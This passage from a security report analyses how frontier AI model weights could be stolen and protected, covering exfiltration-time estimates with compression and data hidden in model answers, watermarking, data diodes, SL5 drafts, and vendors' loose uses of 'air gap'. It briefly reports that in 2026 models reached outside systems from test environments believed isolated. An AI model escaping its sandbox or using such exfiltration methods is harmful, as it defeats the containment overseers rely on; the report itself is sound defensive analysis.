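where *M* is the model's size in bits, *c* is the compressed fraction, *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts and *s* is the share of hidden data. If the operator has a chance *p* of discovering the thief each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*. Their estimates give these times:

| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | 32-fold compression |
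|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

With a 0.1% daily chance of discovery, compression raises the thief's chance of success in the text-only case from about 0.25% to 83%. That daily chance is a guess, and the calculation doesn't raise it when the thief sends more data. The calculation also assumes 32-fold compression, which is more than the researchers tested on Qwen2 models. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single entry, and it suggests that adding images, speech or video can help a thief more than compression.

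In this example, inspecting outgoing data matters more than capping its volume. The service has 100 million daily users and sends them about 3 terabytes of text a day. A cap set at that rate would let the whole uncompressed model out in 1.2 days if nobody checked the content. The theft takes 6,000 days only because the thief has to disguise the data as answers and can't create unlimited accounts. The operator of a busy service should probably spend more on checking outgoing content and finding fake accounts than on fine adjustments to the cap.

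For operators that do use caps, Brown and colleagues point to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt to limit uploads to what customers need and to compress the model's answers. They also suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and speech. The capped line out of the weight store then has to carry only text, because the larger media files are produced outside it.

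#### Three defences inside the model

Brown and colleagues tested three changes to the weights. One was extra training that made a model 3% to 10% harder to compress, so a theft that would have taken 11.6 days might take 12.8.

In another, the operator regularly rearranges the model's weights in a way that doesn't affect its answers, so pieces stolen on different days no longer fit together. This could also help an operator with many copies of the model, because a thief couldn't simply combine parts taken from different copies. But the researchers found that a thief can undo much of the rearrangement, and they easily restored one layer of a model to working order. Restoring a whole model was much harder, so the defence may still delay a thief somewhat.

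They were most positive about a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records which data centre a copy came from and when. Adding it to a layer takes about a tenth of a second on one GPU, and they could still read the mark without errors after further training. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it, and heavy compression might also damage it. A watermark helps the owner prove where a stolen model came from and find the leak, but it doesn't prevent theft. It is most useful to an owner with copies in many places.

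### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues tell each organisation to set the cap according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects, and they list specific thresholds as an open question. Uncertainty about compression makes it hard to choose a cap. Under RAND's limit of 5% a year, stealing an uncompressed model would take 20 years, but if hundredfold compression turned out to work, it would take less than three months.

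The security of encrypted long-distance links is another open question. Encryptors also make these links less reliable, because a link has to shut down if one of its encryptors fails. If each of two encryptors works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with one. The draft leaves open how to add spares without creating a way around the encryption.

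The limits on connections could prevent a developer from training one model at several sites. The machines in a training run regularly exchange gradients, the corrections that each group computes for the weights. For a trillion-parameter model at 2 bytes per correction, a full exchange is 2 terabytes, which would take 231 days at a cap of 100 kilobytes per second.

The exchanges would therefore have to go by courier. Thiergart and colleagues offer one admittedly speculative example, in which sites train separately by reinforcement learning (learning from scored attempts) and exchange drives once a day. Standard training methods exchange corrections after every step, often many times an hour, so developers would need methods that tolerate long gaps between exchanges. Without them, a developer whose largest training run doesn't fit in one facility would have to give up either the run or the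 draft's protection. The task force has asked for evidence on the security of long-distance links and for ideas for training without such links.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for a purpose-built SL5 facility that avoids the training problem by only running trained models. The design divides the system into strict partitions, connects them with data diodes, and uses formally verified (mathematically proven) protocols for messages between them.

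*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) applies two standard computer security models that explain the appeal of diodes. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a system that can't send information out can't leak secrets, even if an intruder controls it. Under the Biba model, less trustworthy systems can't corrupt a system that receives nothing from them.

An inference service has to receive questions and send answers, so neither guarantee can cover all of it, but partitioning the service lets each guarantee cover some of its parts. In the four-server cluster, for example, one machine might collect questions and pass them through a diode to the GPU servers. Another diode would carry the answers to a machine that only checks and releases them. An intruder on the GPU servers couldn't send anything back to the machine that collects questions. The weights could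 leave over the network only on the answer path, so the company could concentrate its inspection and its cap there.

The two diodes still form a two-way link, so the isolation depends heavily on the protocols. A proof could show that the checking machine accepts only text of a certain length. This restriction, like the format check in a cross-domain device, would stop raw pieces of the weight files but not data hidden in the wording of an answer.

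Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, described a very similar design in March. Comer works at RAND, and the talk probably reflects the same project. They began with the losses they wanted to prevent, listed the steps that running a model requires, and cut every step and feature they could do without. They ended up with these choices:

| Topic | Choice | Likely effect on users |
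|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, for work that tolerates delay | No live conversation |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | New features and fixes wait for a planned replacement |
| Equipment | Custom and special-purpose | Higher cost and fewer suppliers |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | New models and spare parts arrive rarely |
| People | As few as possible on site | Slow repairs |

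RAND's August design allows limited connectivity, so it may be slightly less strict than the March version. A bandwidth cap would suit either design well. A centre that sends out 1,000 answers a day at 4 kilobytes each releases 4 megabytes a day. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 685 years to leave, or nearly 7 years if compressed a hundredfold.

Comer and Young also concluded that starting with a general-purpose system and adding controls has "limited upside". The draft SL5 standard takes roughly that approach, since it is a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of controls. Thiergart and colleagues chose that form because many organisations already use the catalogue and could adopt the additions more easily. Their network also has to support research, which needs new code every day and so can't be done in a centre with fixed software. A developer could reasonably use the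 draft's approach where it trains models and RAND's where it runs the finished models for its most sensitive customers.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, but it now says that developers can build these centres with proven technology. The two statements are compatible because the new design does far less than the systems RAND considered in 2024. RAND has based the newer claim on a design rather than experience with a working centre, and it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. It recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that wants a chat assistant for its staff would find it hard to work within the restrictions, and a vendor that offers such an assistant from a "secure inference data centre" should explain which restrictions it has dropped.

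## What vendors call an air gap, compared with the formal classes

Most buyers see the term "air gap" in product documentation before they read a standard. Cloud and software companies use it for at least five things: a site with no outside connection, a cloud platform that can run without one, a government cloud region on its own network, software that works without internet access, and a backup that an intruder can't delete, stored in an ordinary cloud. A vendor's manual is good evidence of how the vendor uses the term, since customers have to follow it to make the product work, but it is weaker evidence of how any one installation is wired.

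### A site with no outside connection

Google sells its Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's own data centre, in "connected" and "air-gapped" editions. The air-gapped edition arrives as racks of equipment from Google's hardware partners. According to Google, it needs no connection to Google Cloud, and its data and management networks link components on the premises. In a datasheet, Google says the management tools don't need the internet and describes the product as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity".

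To install it, someone downloads the software on a machine with internet access, copies it to an external hard drive or thumb drive, and carries the drive to the site. They then check the files against a checksum, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Google accepts SHA256 and MD5 checksums. SHA256 is safer, because researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 value. Either way, the expected value has to reach the site by a separate route, since anyone who tampered with the files on the drive could also have replaced a checksum stored beside them.

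An installation run this way can be a true air gap, but saying that it needs no connection doesn't rule out connecting it to something else. The platform can spread over several data centres and keep backups at a remote one, which normally requires network links between sites. Staff who use a model on it from their desks also need a link. Telindus, a Luxembourg IT company, describes its version as "truly air-gapped" in *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, but also offers customers "private access", presumably over a network. That service may well be separate from Google and the internet, but its customers are connected to it.

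Google calls the product "fully managed", but nobody can manage a disconnected site from Google's offices. In some countries a local partner does the work. Telindus installs, updates and supports the system in Luxembourg. TelecomTalk's *Airtel's Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity* reports that Airtel's staff manage deployments on site in India. The buyer faces less risk from remote administrators, but the partner's staff can enter the room and have good reasons to bring drives into it.

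Google warns that its usual support interface may not be available and refers customers to their account manager. Its overview doesn't cover licence renewal or telemetry (the usage and fault data that a product sends to its maker), so a buyer needs written answers on both. Google also offers its own AI models on the platform. If a customer uses them, the customer's building holds weights that Google presumably wants to keep from the customer.

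Other companies describe isolated sites more loosely. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, offers US agencies a way to train NVIDIA's open Nemotron models on their own equipment and keep the resulting weights. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes these environments as separate from "unsecured networks". That wording would allow a permanent connection to any network the agency considers secure.

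### A platform that can run disconnected

Azure Local is Microsoft software for running cloud services on the customer's own hardware. Customers normally manage it through Azure, Microsoft's public cloud. An option called disconnected operations moves the control plane (the software that creates and manages everything else) onto a dedicated cluster of at least three machines at the customer's site.

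Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* explains that customers choose between "Limited connectivity" and "Air-gapped" on the order form. With limited connectivity, the customer can connect the control plane to Azure to simplify updates and support, while traffic from the other machines stays local. With the air-gapped option, the customer carries updates in and fault logs out. Microsoft notes that a site can run fully disconnected in either mode.

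A vendor that says it "uses Azure Local disconnected operations" could have made either choice. The difference matters because the optional link connects the outside world to the management side, so an intruder who came in through it would reach the software that controls every virtual machine on the site. The form only records how the customer intends to deploy the product, so choosing "Air-gapped" on it doesn't disconnect anything.

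The licence is a file of less than 1 kilobyte. The customer downloads it along with more than 250 gigabytes of software and can bring it in on portable media. Microsoft charges by the number of processor cores the customer declares, so billing doesn't depend on usage reports. Microsoft says the record in Azure holds no metadata from the installation.

The size of the download creates a problem for a weight store, because a drive that can bring in 250 gigabytes can also carry that much out. If the compression that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model also worked on a very large one, a trillion-parameter model would fit on that drive with about 100 gigabytes to spare. An operator could reduce this risk by keeping the large drives in the room permanently and exporting logs on a much smaller one.

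Microsoft's *Disconnected operations overview* states that the customer's own staff or a partner must run the system, and that Microsoft sells it only to organisations with a valid business need to disconnect. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analyst firm, observed that Microsoft had not defined what counts as a valid need, and that a cloud connection makes it easier for Microsoft to bill customers.

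Some functions also lag behind those of the connected product. In April 2026 Microsoft still listed its service for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, as a preview. An opinion article in Computer Weekly argued that the service "fails completely" in fully air-gapped deployments. Companies often serve models on Kubernetes, so a buyer should confirm before signing that the service works without a connection. A team that discovers the problem afterwards will be tempted to connect the system to a network.

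### A government cloud region

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for classified US government work. A region is a group of data centres that a provider operates as one location. Microsoft's classified clouds are physically separate from its public cloud. They have their own data centres, their own staff of US citizens and fibre separate from the commercial network, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021).

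Companies also use the term "air gap" for their classified cloud regions. Microsoft used it for its Top Secret regions in *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions*. Carahsoft, a reseller, applies it to the Secret level in *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, and AWS describes its Secret Region as "an air-gapped cloud" on its public-sector blog.

But customers have to be able to reach a cloud region to use it. Microsoft's *Azure Government Secret* advertises native connections to classified networks, with optional private high-bandwidth lines, for three regions more than 500 miles apart. AWS offers dedicated lines from a customer's network to its two Secret regions, the newer of which is in the western United States (AWS, 2025). It has also extended DataSync, a service that automates file transfers over a network, to the Secret Region (AWS, 2025).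 These regions fail both conditions of the strict definition because cables connect them to their users and software moves the data.

Some automated routes even connect the unclassified and classified sides. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the US military's IT, uses an AWS cross-domain service to move data between its unclassified and classified software-development environments. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, presents it as a faster replacement for burning CDs and carrying them across. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes a service called AWS Diode, which controlled data entering AWS's classified regions and which customers could operate through an API. AWS now marks that document as historical, so it isn't a guide to the current service.

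AWS administers the region, and customers have few ways to add their own protection. They cannot place hardware in AWS's data centres, so they cannot install their own diode on the boundary. They can buy other companies' software through a marketplace inside the Secret Region. AWS's page for the Secret Regions doesn't explain how AWS delivers its own updates or whether its support staff can connect from outside.

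Few private buyers can use such a region. In 2026 Amazon opened its Secret cloud to private organisations' own classified workloads, but only for those with government clearance, and the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was the first. If an AI vendor says it serves government customers from an air-gapped region, its commercial customers are probably using other copies of the same model on ordinary servers.

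### Software that works without the internet

NVIDIA packages model-serving software as NVIDIA Inference Microservices (NIM). NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment* gives instructions for running one with no internet connection:

1. On a connected machine, the customer uses an access key to download the model weights and prepare them for transfer.
2. The customer moves the files to the isolated machine.
3. The isolated machine loads the weights from its own storage, with no access keys and no outgoing traffic.

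Leaving out the keys is sensible because an intruder on the isolated machine then can't steal them. The customer itself runs the software and repeats the process for each new model.

The transfer step shows how far NVIDIA's meaning is from Shirey's. A customer can carry files over on a USB drive, but NVIDIA also permits the copying programs scp and rsync over a "one-way or out-of-band SSH path". SSH, a protocol for logging in to another machine and exchanging files with it, needs replies, so the path carries data in both directions. A machine with such a path has a network connection, and software transfers the files.

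NVIDIA's sample commands also don't disconnect the machine. They start the software and open a port so that users can send it questions, but they don't block outgoing traffic. The same commands would work on a server with full internet access. In one variant, the software must be online the first time it starts and can then restart offline from saved files, so a server that has no connection now may have been on the internet recently.

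This use of the term is convenient for an engineer looking for installation instructions, and NVIDIA doesn't claim that the software isolates anything. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's guide uses "air gap" as another name for a disconnected network. In its *NVIDIA NIM Air-gap deployment guide*, DataRobot, which sells AI software, describes "air-gapped" clusters as those without direct internet connectivity and tells customers to put the weights in a storage system inside the secured network. The four-server cluster from earlier would qualify, even though its storage server shares a switch with the office.

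Some vendors separate the terms. Spectro Cloud advertises a platform for AI agents (programs that use a model to do tasks) for connected, disconnected and air-gapped deployments, according to Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026). The list implies that the last two differ but doesn't explain how. The platform can also send its audit records to Microsoft Sentinel, a monitoring service in Microsoft's cloud. Staff at an air-gapped site would have to carry those records out by hand or do the monitoring themselves.

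### A "logically air-gapped" backup

Ransomware gangs encrypt a company's data and demand payment to restore it. They often look for the backups first, because a victim with good backups has much less reason to pay. An intruder with an administrator's password can usually delete backups stored in the same cloud account as the original data.

AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a product for this problem. AWS encrypts the backups and keeps them in an account owned by its backup service. It locks them for a period the customer chooses, at least seven days, during which nobody can delete or overwrite them. If the customer loses its own account, a group of people it named in advance can approve a recovery. AWS promotes this feature as protection even against the loss of a customer's whole organisation on AWS.

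The lock period needs to be longer than the time an intruder is likely to go unnoticed. Suppose a company makes daily backups, an intruder gets in on 1 March, and the company's files become unreadable on 20 March. With a seven-day lock period, the oldest surviving backup is from 13 March and may contain the intruder's hidden tools. With a 35-day period, the company still has the backup from 28 February.

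None of this is an air gap in the strict sense. Customers reach the vault through the same website and software interface as the rest of AWS, and it can receive scheduled copies automatically. AWS's storage blog describes the backups as "physically isolated from your workloads". They may be on different disks, but a separate account is an administrative boundary, and a network still connects the backups to the workloads. Veeam, a backup company, likewise calls copies in ordinary Amazon storage logically air-gapped from the customer's production systems.

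The vendors still have a good case for online vaults. A remote intruder can't reach a tape in a safe, but someone has to take it there. If that happens once a week, the company can lose a week of work. An online vault can hold this morning's copy and start restoring it within minutes. For a company mainly worried about ransomware, the vault may be the better purchase, and few such companies would gain much from disputing whether it is an air gap.

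The vault does little to prevent theft, because a thief can copy model weights without deleting anything and the lock doesn't prevent reading. The owner can share a vault with accounts in other organisations, and each of those can restore a full copy. Encryption helps if someone steals the disks, but it doesn't stop someone who has permission to restore. RAND suggested GovCloud for weights at SL3, but AWS doesn't offer the vault there.

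### The five uses beside the formal classes

The table compares each use of the term with Shirey's definition, the nearest class in the industrial standards and the nearest mechanism from defence and intelligence work. The matches are based on the vendors' descriptions of their products, so an assessor who inspects an actual installation might classify it differently.

| Vendors' use | Strict air gap? | Nearest industrial control class | Nearest high-assurance mechanism |
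|---|---|---|---|
| Site with no outside connection (Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped) | Yes, if people carry all data across and no user or second site has a line in | IEC SL4's isolation of critical networks, though this still allows a controlled connection | Hand-carried media with human review |
| Platform that can run disconnected (Azure Local disconnected operations) | Only while nobody connects it | IEC SL3's requirements for island mode and for services that work without outside networks | None |
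| Government cloud region (AWS Secret, Azure Government Secret) | No: lines join it to users, and software moves data | IEC SL4's isolation of critical networks, with controlled conduits | Impact Level 6 separation, with cross-domain devices |
| Software that works offline (NVIDIA NIM) | The definition doesn't apply to software alone | None | None |
| "Logically air-gapped" backup (AWS Backup) | No: software copies data across a network | IEC SL1's logical segmentation, at most | Separation by software (NIST's SC-50) |

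The closest match in the table is between Azure Local and IEC SL3, which requires the ability to cut outside connections and keep working. Microsoft sells that ability. But SL3 is only a capability level, so a site can meet it and still stay connected all year. No defence mechanism corresponds to a barrier that the operator may or may not put up.

No industrial class covers a fully isolated site, because most plants have to send data out. IEC SL4 is the nearest, but a site with no outside cable could still fail SL4's other requirements, such as those for authentication.

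The defence category fits a government region better than ANSSI's class 4 does, because agencies designed it for clouds that many users connect to. Class 4 also calls for separate equipment, but it rules out traffic coming in from the business network, and a cloud region receives requests and files from its customers all day.

Offline software has no match in either column. The industrial classes apply to zones and their boundaries, and a program sits inside a zone. Software that runs offline can help a zone meet the IEC SL3 requirement to work without outside services, but it doesn't show how the zone is connected to other networks.

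The backup vault fits the isolation classes badly because they define which traffic may cross a boundary, while the vault mainly protects against deletion. IEC 62443 covers availability under a separate heading, where a locked backup would count for much more. Judging the vault only by its network separation would underrate it as a defence against ransomware. Calling it an air gap suggests more protection against theft than it provides.

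### Different protections under one name

The strict and logical meanings of "air gap" can conflict. A company that wants its weight store strictly air-gapped can't also copy it nightly to a logically air-gapped vault, because the copying needs a network connection. A vendor that advertises both should be able to explain which systems each term covers.

The four-server company could use the term "air gap" in three of its commercial senses without changing any cabling. It could follow NVIDIA's instructions on its GPU servers, choose "Air-gapped" on Microsoft's form and keep its office backups in the AWS vault. Each step might be worthwhile, but the storage server would still be connected to the office switch, so an intruder in the office would have the same route to the weights as before.

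The products also keep different people out. Google's edition keeps out Google and the internet, while a government region keeps out the public cloud and lets cleared users in. The vault keeps out anyone who has taken over the customer's account, but it doesn't keep out AWS. Buyers of model services mostly worry about thieves, the vendor's own staff and other customers, and these products give each group a different degree of access.

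A system's location on the customer's premises doesn't show whether it is air-gapped. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that Anthropic's Claude models can now run in customers' own data centres, on equipment that AWS calls AI Factories. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS installs and operates the equipment and claims "zero operator access" to the customer's data. To operate the equipment, AWS needs either staff on site or a remote connection, and its claim about data access doesn't show which it uses.

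The isolation there has to work in two directions. The customer wants to keep its prompts from AWS and Anthropic, and Anthropic wants to keep the weights from the customer, who doesn't get to download the model. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* reports that AWS also claims the equipment meets security requirements Anthropic set for this use, but points out that the security claims come from the companies themselves. A bank could be fully satisfied with how the system protects its prompts without learning anything about how well it protects the weights, or the other way round.

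### Questions that make the claim checkable

A vendor that knows its own system should be able to answer these in a page or two:

1. **What is it air-gapped from?** The answer should name networks: the internet, the vendor's offices, its public cloud, the users. "External networks" is too vague.
2. **Which copies of the weights are inside?** If the inference servers are outside, the claim covers storage only.
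3. **Is it disconnected now, or only able to be?** The vendor should give the date of the last connection and the reason for it.
4. **Which equipment connects to both sides?** This includes management controllers, monitoring, backups and the devices that carry users' requests.
5. **How did the last update get in, and what came out?** For a strict air gap, there should be a date, a drive and the name of the person who carried it.
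6. **How does the licence renew?** Some software stops working if it can't contact its maker, so the vendor should explain what happens on the day the licence expires.
7. **Who has administrator rights, who employs them, and where can they log in from?** A local partner or cloud provider may hold more access than the vendor does.
8. **How does the maker diagnose a fault?** If staff export logs, someone should check them first. If the maker can log in remotely, there is a connection.
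9. **Which harm is it meant to prevent?** Theft, deletion and loss of service call for different barriers.

A vendor with a real air gap could turn its answers into a statement like this: "Since 3 March, no cable or radio link has joined the storage room to any other network. The room holds every copy of the model except those on the inference servers, which are online. Two of our own employees bring in updates on drives that then stay in the room." Someone with access to the room and its records could check each sentence.

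## What AI developers disclose about their own weight storage

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of how it protects its weights, but a buyer could use it to answer only a few of the nine questions above. OpenAI has described a clear rule for its research network and made some broader proposals and promises.

### Anthropic's rate limits and isolated prototype

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and doesn't correspond to SL3 on RAND's or IEC's scale. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls, most of which other security-conscious companies also use. For example, an employee who needs access to weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the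 access expires after a limited time.

Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the environments that hold weights. It considered this control more experimental and called its first version "preliminary". It expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. It also thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks, and described the limits as a step in that direction.

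In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed limits on outbound bandwidth first among ten notable controls, but claimed only that they make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic did not give the rate, so a limit that let a 2-terabyte model out in six hours would still fit the description. The list also includes network segmentation between environments of different sensitivity, which could mean separate cables or VLANs on one switch.

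The February report shows that Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service, so many of the copies must be in those clouds. The 2025 report lists the controls that such partners must have, including "logical separation". Anthropic rarely names a class of separation, and this is the weaker class. The published requirement doesn't include separate switches or cables, though a partner may do more than it requires. Anthropic also has a version for national security work, Claude Gov, which runs in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, but commercial customers use other copies.

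*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. It concludes that Anthropic probably couldn't stop a corporate espionage team at one of those hosts, despite having committed to do so. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied with a note that the author wasn't sure how to interpret. The premise is sound, since whoever runs the physical network can rewire it, but the conclusion depends on the hosts' internal controls, which outsiders can't see.

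Anthropic published a second Risk Report in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again listed ten controls but redacted its caveats on six, without saying which. Readers therefore can't tell whether the bandwidth limits and the segmentation work as described or have important exceptions.

The most recent statement is in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a page of goals that Anthropic updates every few months. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under "extreme security practices" and had looked at the systems that would take longest to change for air-gapped operation. It used the prototype mostly to measure lost productivity and did not focus on matching physical security. It has begun putting some of the necessary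 controls into production and plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

In October 2026, Anthropic still described air-gapped operation as something it was working toward. A reseller that calls the commercial Claude models air-gapped is claiming more than Anthropic does. If Anthropic later announces isolated inference, a buyer should ask what the servers are isolated from.

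The roadmap also covers a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. It is designed to verify integrity, but it could also help against theft. An intruder who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers has to change those answers, and the check might catch the changes.

### OpenAI's default denial and its offline proposal

OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a "deny-by-default egress policy" for research systems. Programs on them can connect to the outside only along paths OpenAI has approved. This stops an intruder from sending files directly to their own server, but it helps less if an approved path leads to a service, such as a file store, where the intruder can also open an account. The separation is logical, since someone with enough access could edit the list of approved paths. OpenAI also said that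 an outside consultancy had tested the research environment by trying to break in, and that the company was still considering which security standards might suit that environment.

The rule applies to research, so it doesn't tell a customer how OpenAI separates the servers that run ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, from the same year, explains that those servers are harder to isolate because weights have to be online and decrypted for anyone to use the model. OpenAI nevertheless proposed that AI systems should be able to run offline, isolated from untrusted networks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It also wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reach an authorised GPU. These were proposals for future infrastructure and don't show a buyer what OpenAI had built.

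Other OpenAI documents are vaguer. *Strengthening cyber resilience* mentions egress controls as one of several layers of defence. In a paper for governments that want to host its systems, OpenAI promises "multilayered" security for every deployment.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main document on dangerous capabilities. A buyer who relies on that framework should record which version they read.

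### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral

In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability a model might have. Most were SL2, with higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry. In the terms of IEC 62443, they are target levels, not achieved levels, so a recommendation of SL3 doesn't show that Google's own storage has reached it.

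xAI and Meta also published frameworks in 2025. xAI claimed enough security to stop a motivated thief without state backing from stealing its models. Meta promised protection against hacking and theft for its most dangerous models, as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Both statements are about outcomes, so neither helps a buyer work out how the networks are connected. Mistral has published the weights of its Large 4 model, which leaves it no copy of that model to keep secret.

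### The statements side by side

The table covers the Anthropic and OpenAI statements that describe a network measure.

| Statement | Mechanism | Copies covered | Standard | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report (May 2025) | Limits on outgoing data; no rate given | "Environments" with weights; no breakdown | Its own ASL-3, plus general certificates such as ISO 27001 | Audits of the controls' design; no results given |
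| Anthropic, Risk Report (February 2026) | The same limits, and segmentation; no rate or wiring given | No breakdown | ASL-3, "broadly" aligned with general frameworks | None given for the weight controls |
| Anthropic, roadmap (October 2026) | Prototype for air-gapped work; "isolated" not defined | Inference, as a plan | None given | None given |
| OpenAI, research infrastructure (2024) | Default denial, with a list of approved paths | Research systems | None chosen yet | Break-in test by a consultancy |
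| OpenAI, offline proposal (2024) | Ability to run offline | None; a proposal for future systems | None | None |

The column on copies is the least informative because no developer compares, in these statements, how it protects training checkpoints, stored files and copies on inference servers. Anthropic's bandwidth limits might be much stricter for stored files than for inference. OpenAI's rule might be very effective in research while another copy of the same model runs elsewhere under different rules.

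Developers also mostly vouch for themselves, and an operator can be honestly mistaken about its own network. In 2026 several developers disclosed that models had reached real outside systems from test environments that their operators believed were isolated. In one case, the cause was what Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls a misconfiguration in a third party's setup. These incidents didn't involve weight stores and don't show that anyone could have copied weights, but they are a reason to want someone other than the operator to check that the network is isolated.

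### Outside estimates

In her talk of 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most of the leading developers were finishing RAND's SL2 and moving solidly into SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some were still well below the rest. She said that this was her own estimate and that none of it was public. She probably had better information than most outsiders, since her task force has about 40 members from across the industry. But she did not say which developers were at which level or describe a method that others could repeat. The estimate is also more than a year old, so a vendor that quotes it today is citing one person's view of the industry in 2025.

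According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. If that is right, no frontier developer meets SL5, and it seems doubtful that any meets SL4, since it also covers state attackers.

ASL-3 may not meet even RAND's SL3. RAND expects SL3 to handle attacks by an employee with significant access, but Anthropic's February report puts insiders out of scope for ASL-3 if they have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

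For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field most needed. They conclude that private AI labs, governments and large companies have yet to adopt systematic and lasting security practices, but they don't rate any of these organizations on RAND's scale. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance, and a tamper-resistant module for weights, much like the device RAND wanted for SL5, ranked eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and could gain business if more of them commissioned audits. The paper discloses this. The ranking is still consistent with the gaps in the table above.

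### How much secrecy helps

Anthropic redacts its roadmap partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. The second reason is serious. In 2025 the company said it was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. An intruder could use a list of them to decide where to start, and the redacted caveats in the August report may well contain something similar.

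But developers already publish information that seems at least as useful to an attacker as details of their network isolation. Anthropic has named ten of its controls and said publicly which attackers it can't stop. A foreign intelligence agency probably learns more from that admission than it would from knowing that the weight servers have their own switches. Anthropic also shares the unredacted roadmap with every full-time employee, so an agency that recruits one of them can read it.

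The cost of disclosure depends on the fact in question. This is one way to sort them:

| Fact | What an attacker gains | Suitable disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of copies are inside the boundary | Little; anyone can guess that inference servers hold copies | Public |
| Whether the separation is physical or logical | Little; an intruder would soon find out | Public |
| Shortest time in which the whole model could leave over the network | Little, if hardware sets the limit | Public, as a minimum number of days |
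| Who checked the boundary, when, and what they inspected | Almost nothing | Public |
| Whether the management network is shared | A hint about which route to try | Confidential, to large customers |
| The data rate that sets off an alarm | How slowly to steal | Confidential, to an assessor |
| Exceptions to the controls | Possibly a way in | Confidential, to an assessor |

If a hardware cap means that copying the weights takes at least 200 days, publishing that figure doesn't help a thief go faster. Publishing the transfer rate that triggers an alarm would help a thief, who could then stay just below it. Anthropic's limits seem to combine a cap with an alarm, so the company could publish the minimum copying time and keep the alarm settings secret.

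A developer would embarrass itself, and might attract thieves, by disclosing that its weights could be copied out of its network in three hours. Silence is therefore slight evidence of a weak arrangement, but developers also stay silent because lawyers are cautious and few customers ask. A buyer should treat an undisclosed arrangement as unknown and ask the developer about it.

Confidential review has worked for other subjects. Anthropic showed METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, all the redacted text from its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In 2026 it gave METR non-public material on the risk from automated research. METR could still criticise the result in public, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

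Anthropic could do the same for weight storage by having an outside reviewer read the six redacted caveats and publish one sentence on whether any of them undermines the bandwidth limits or the segmentation. An attacker would learn very little from that sentence, especially if the answer was no. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic.

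## Testing and inspecting the separation

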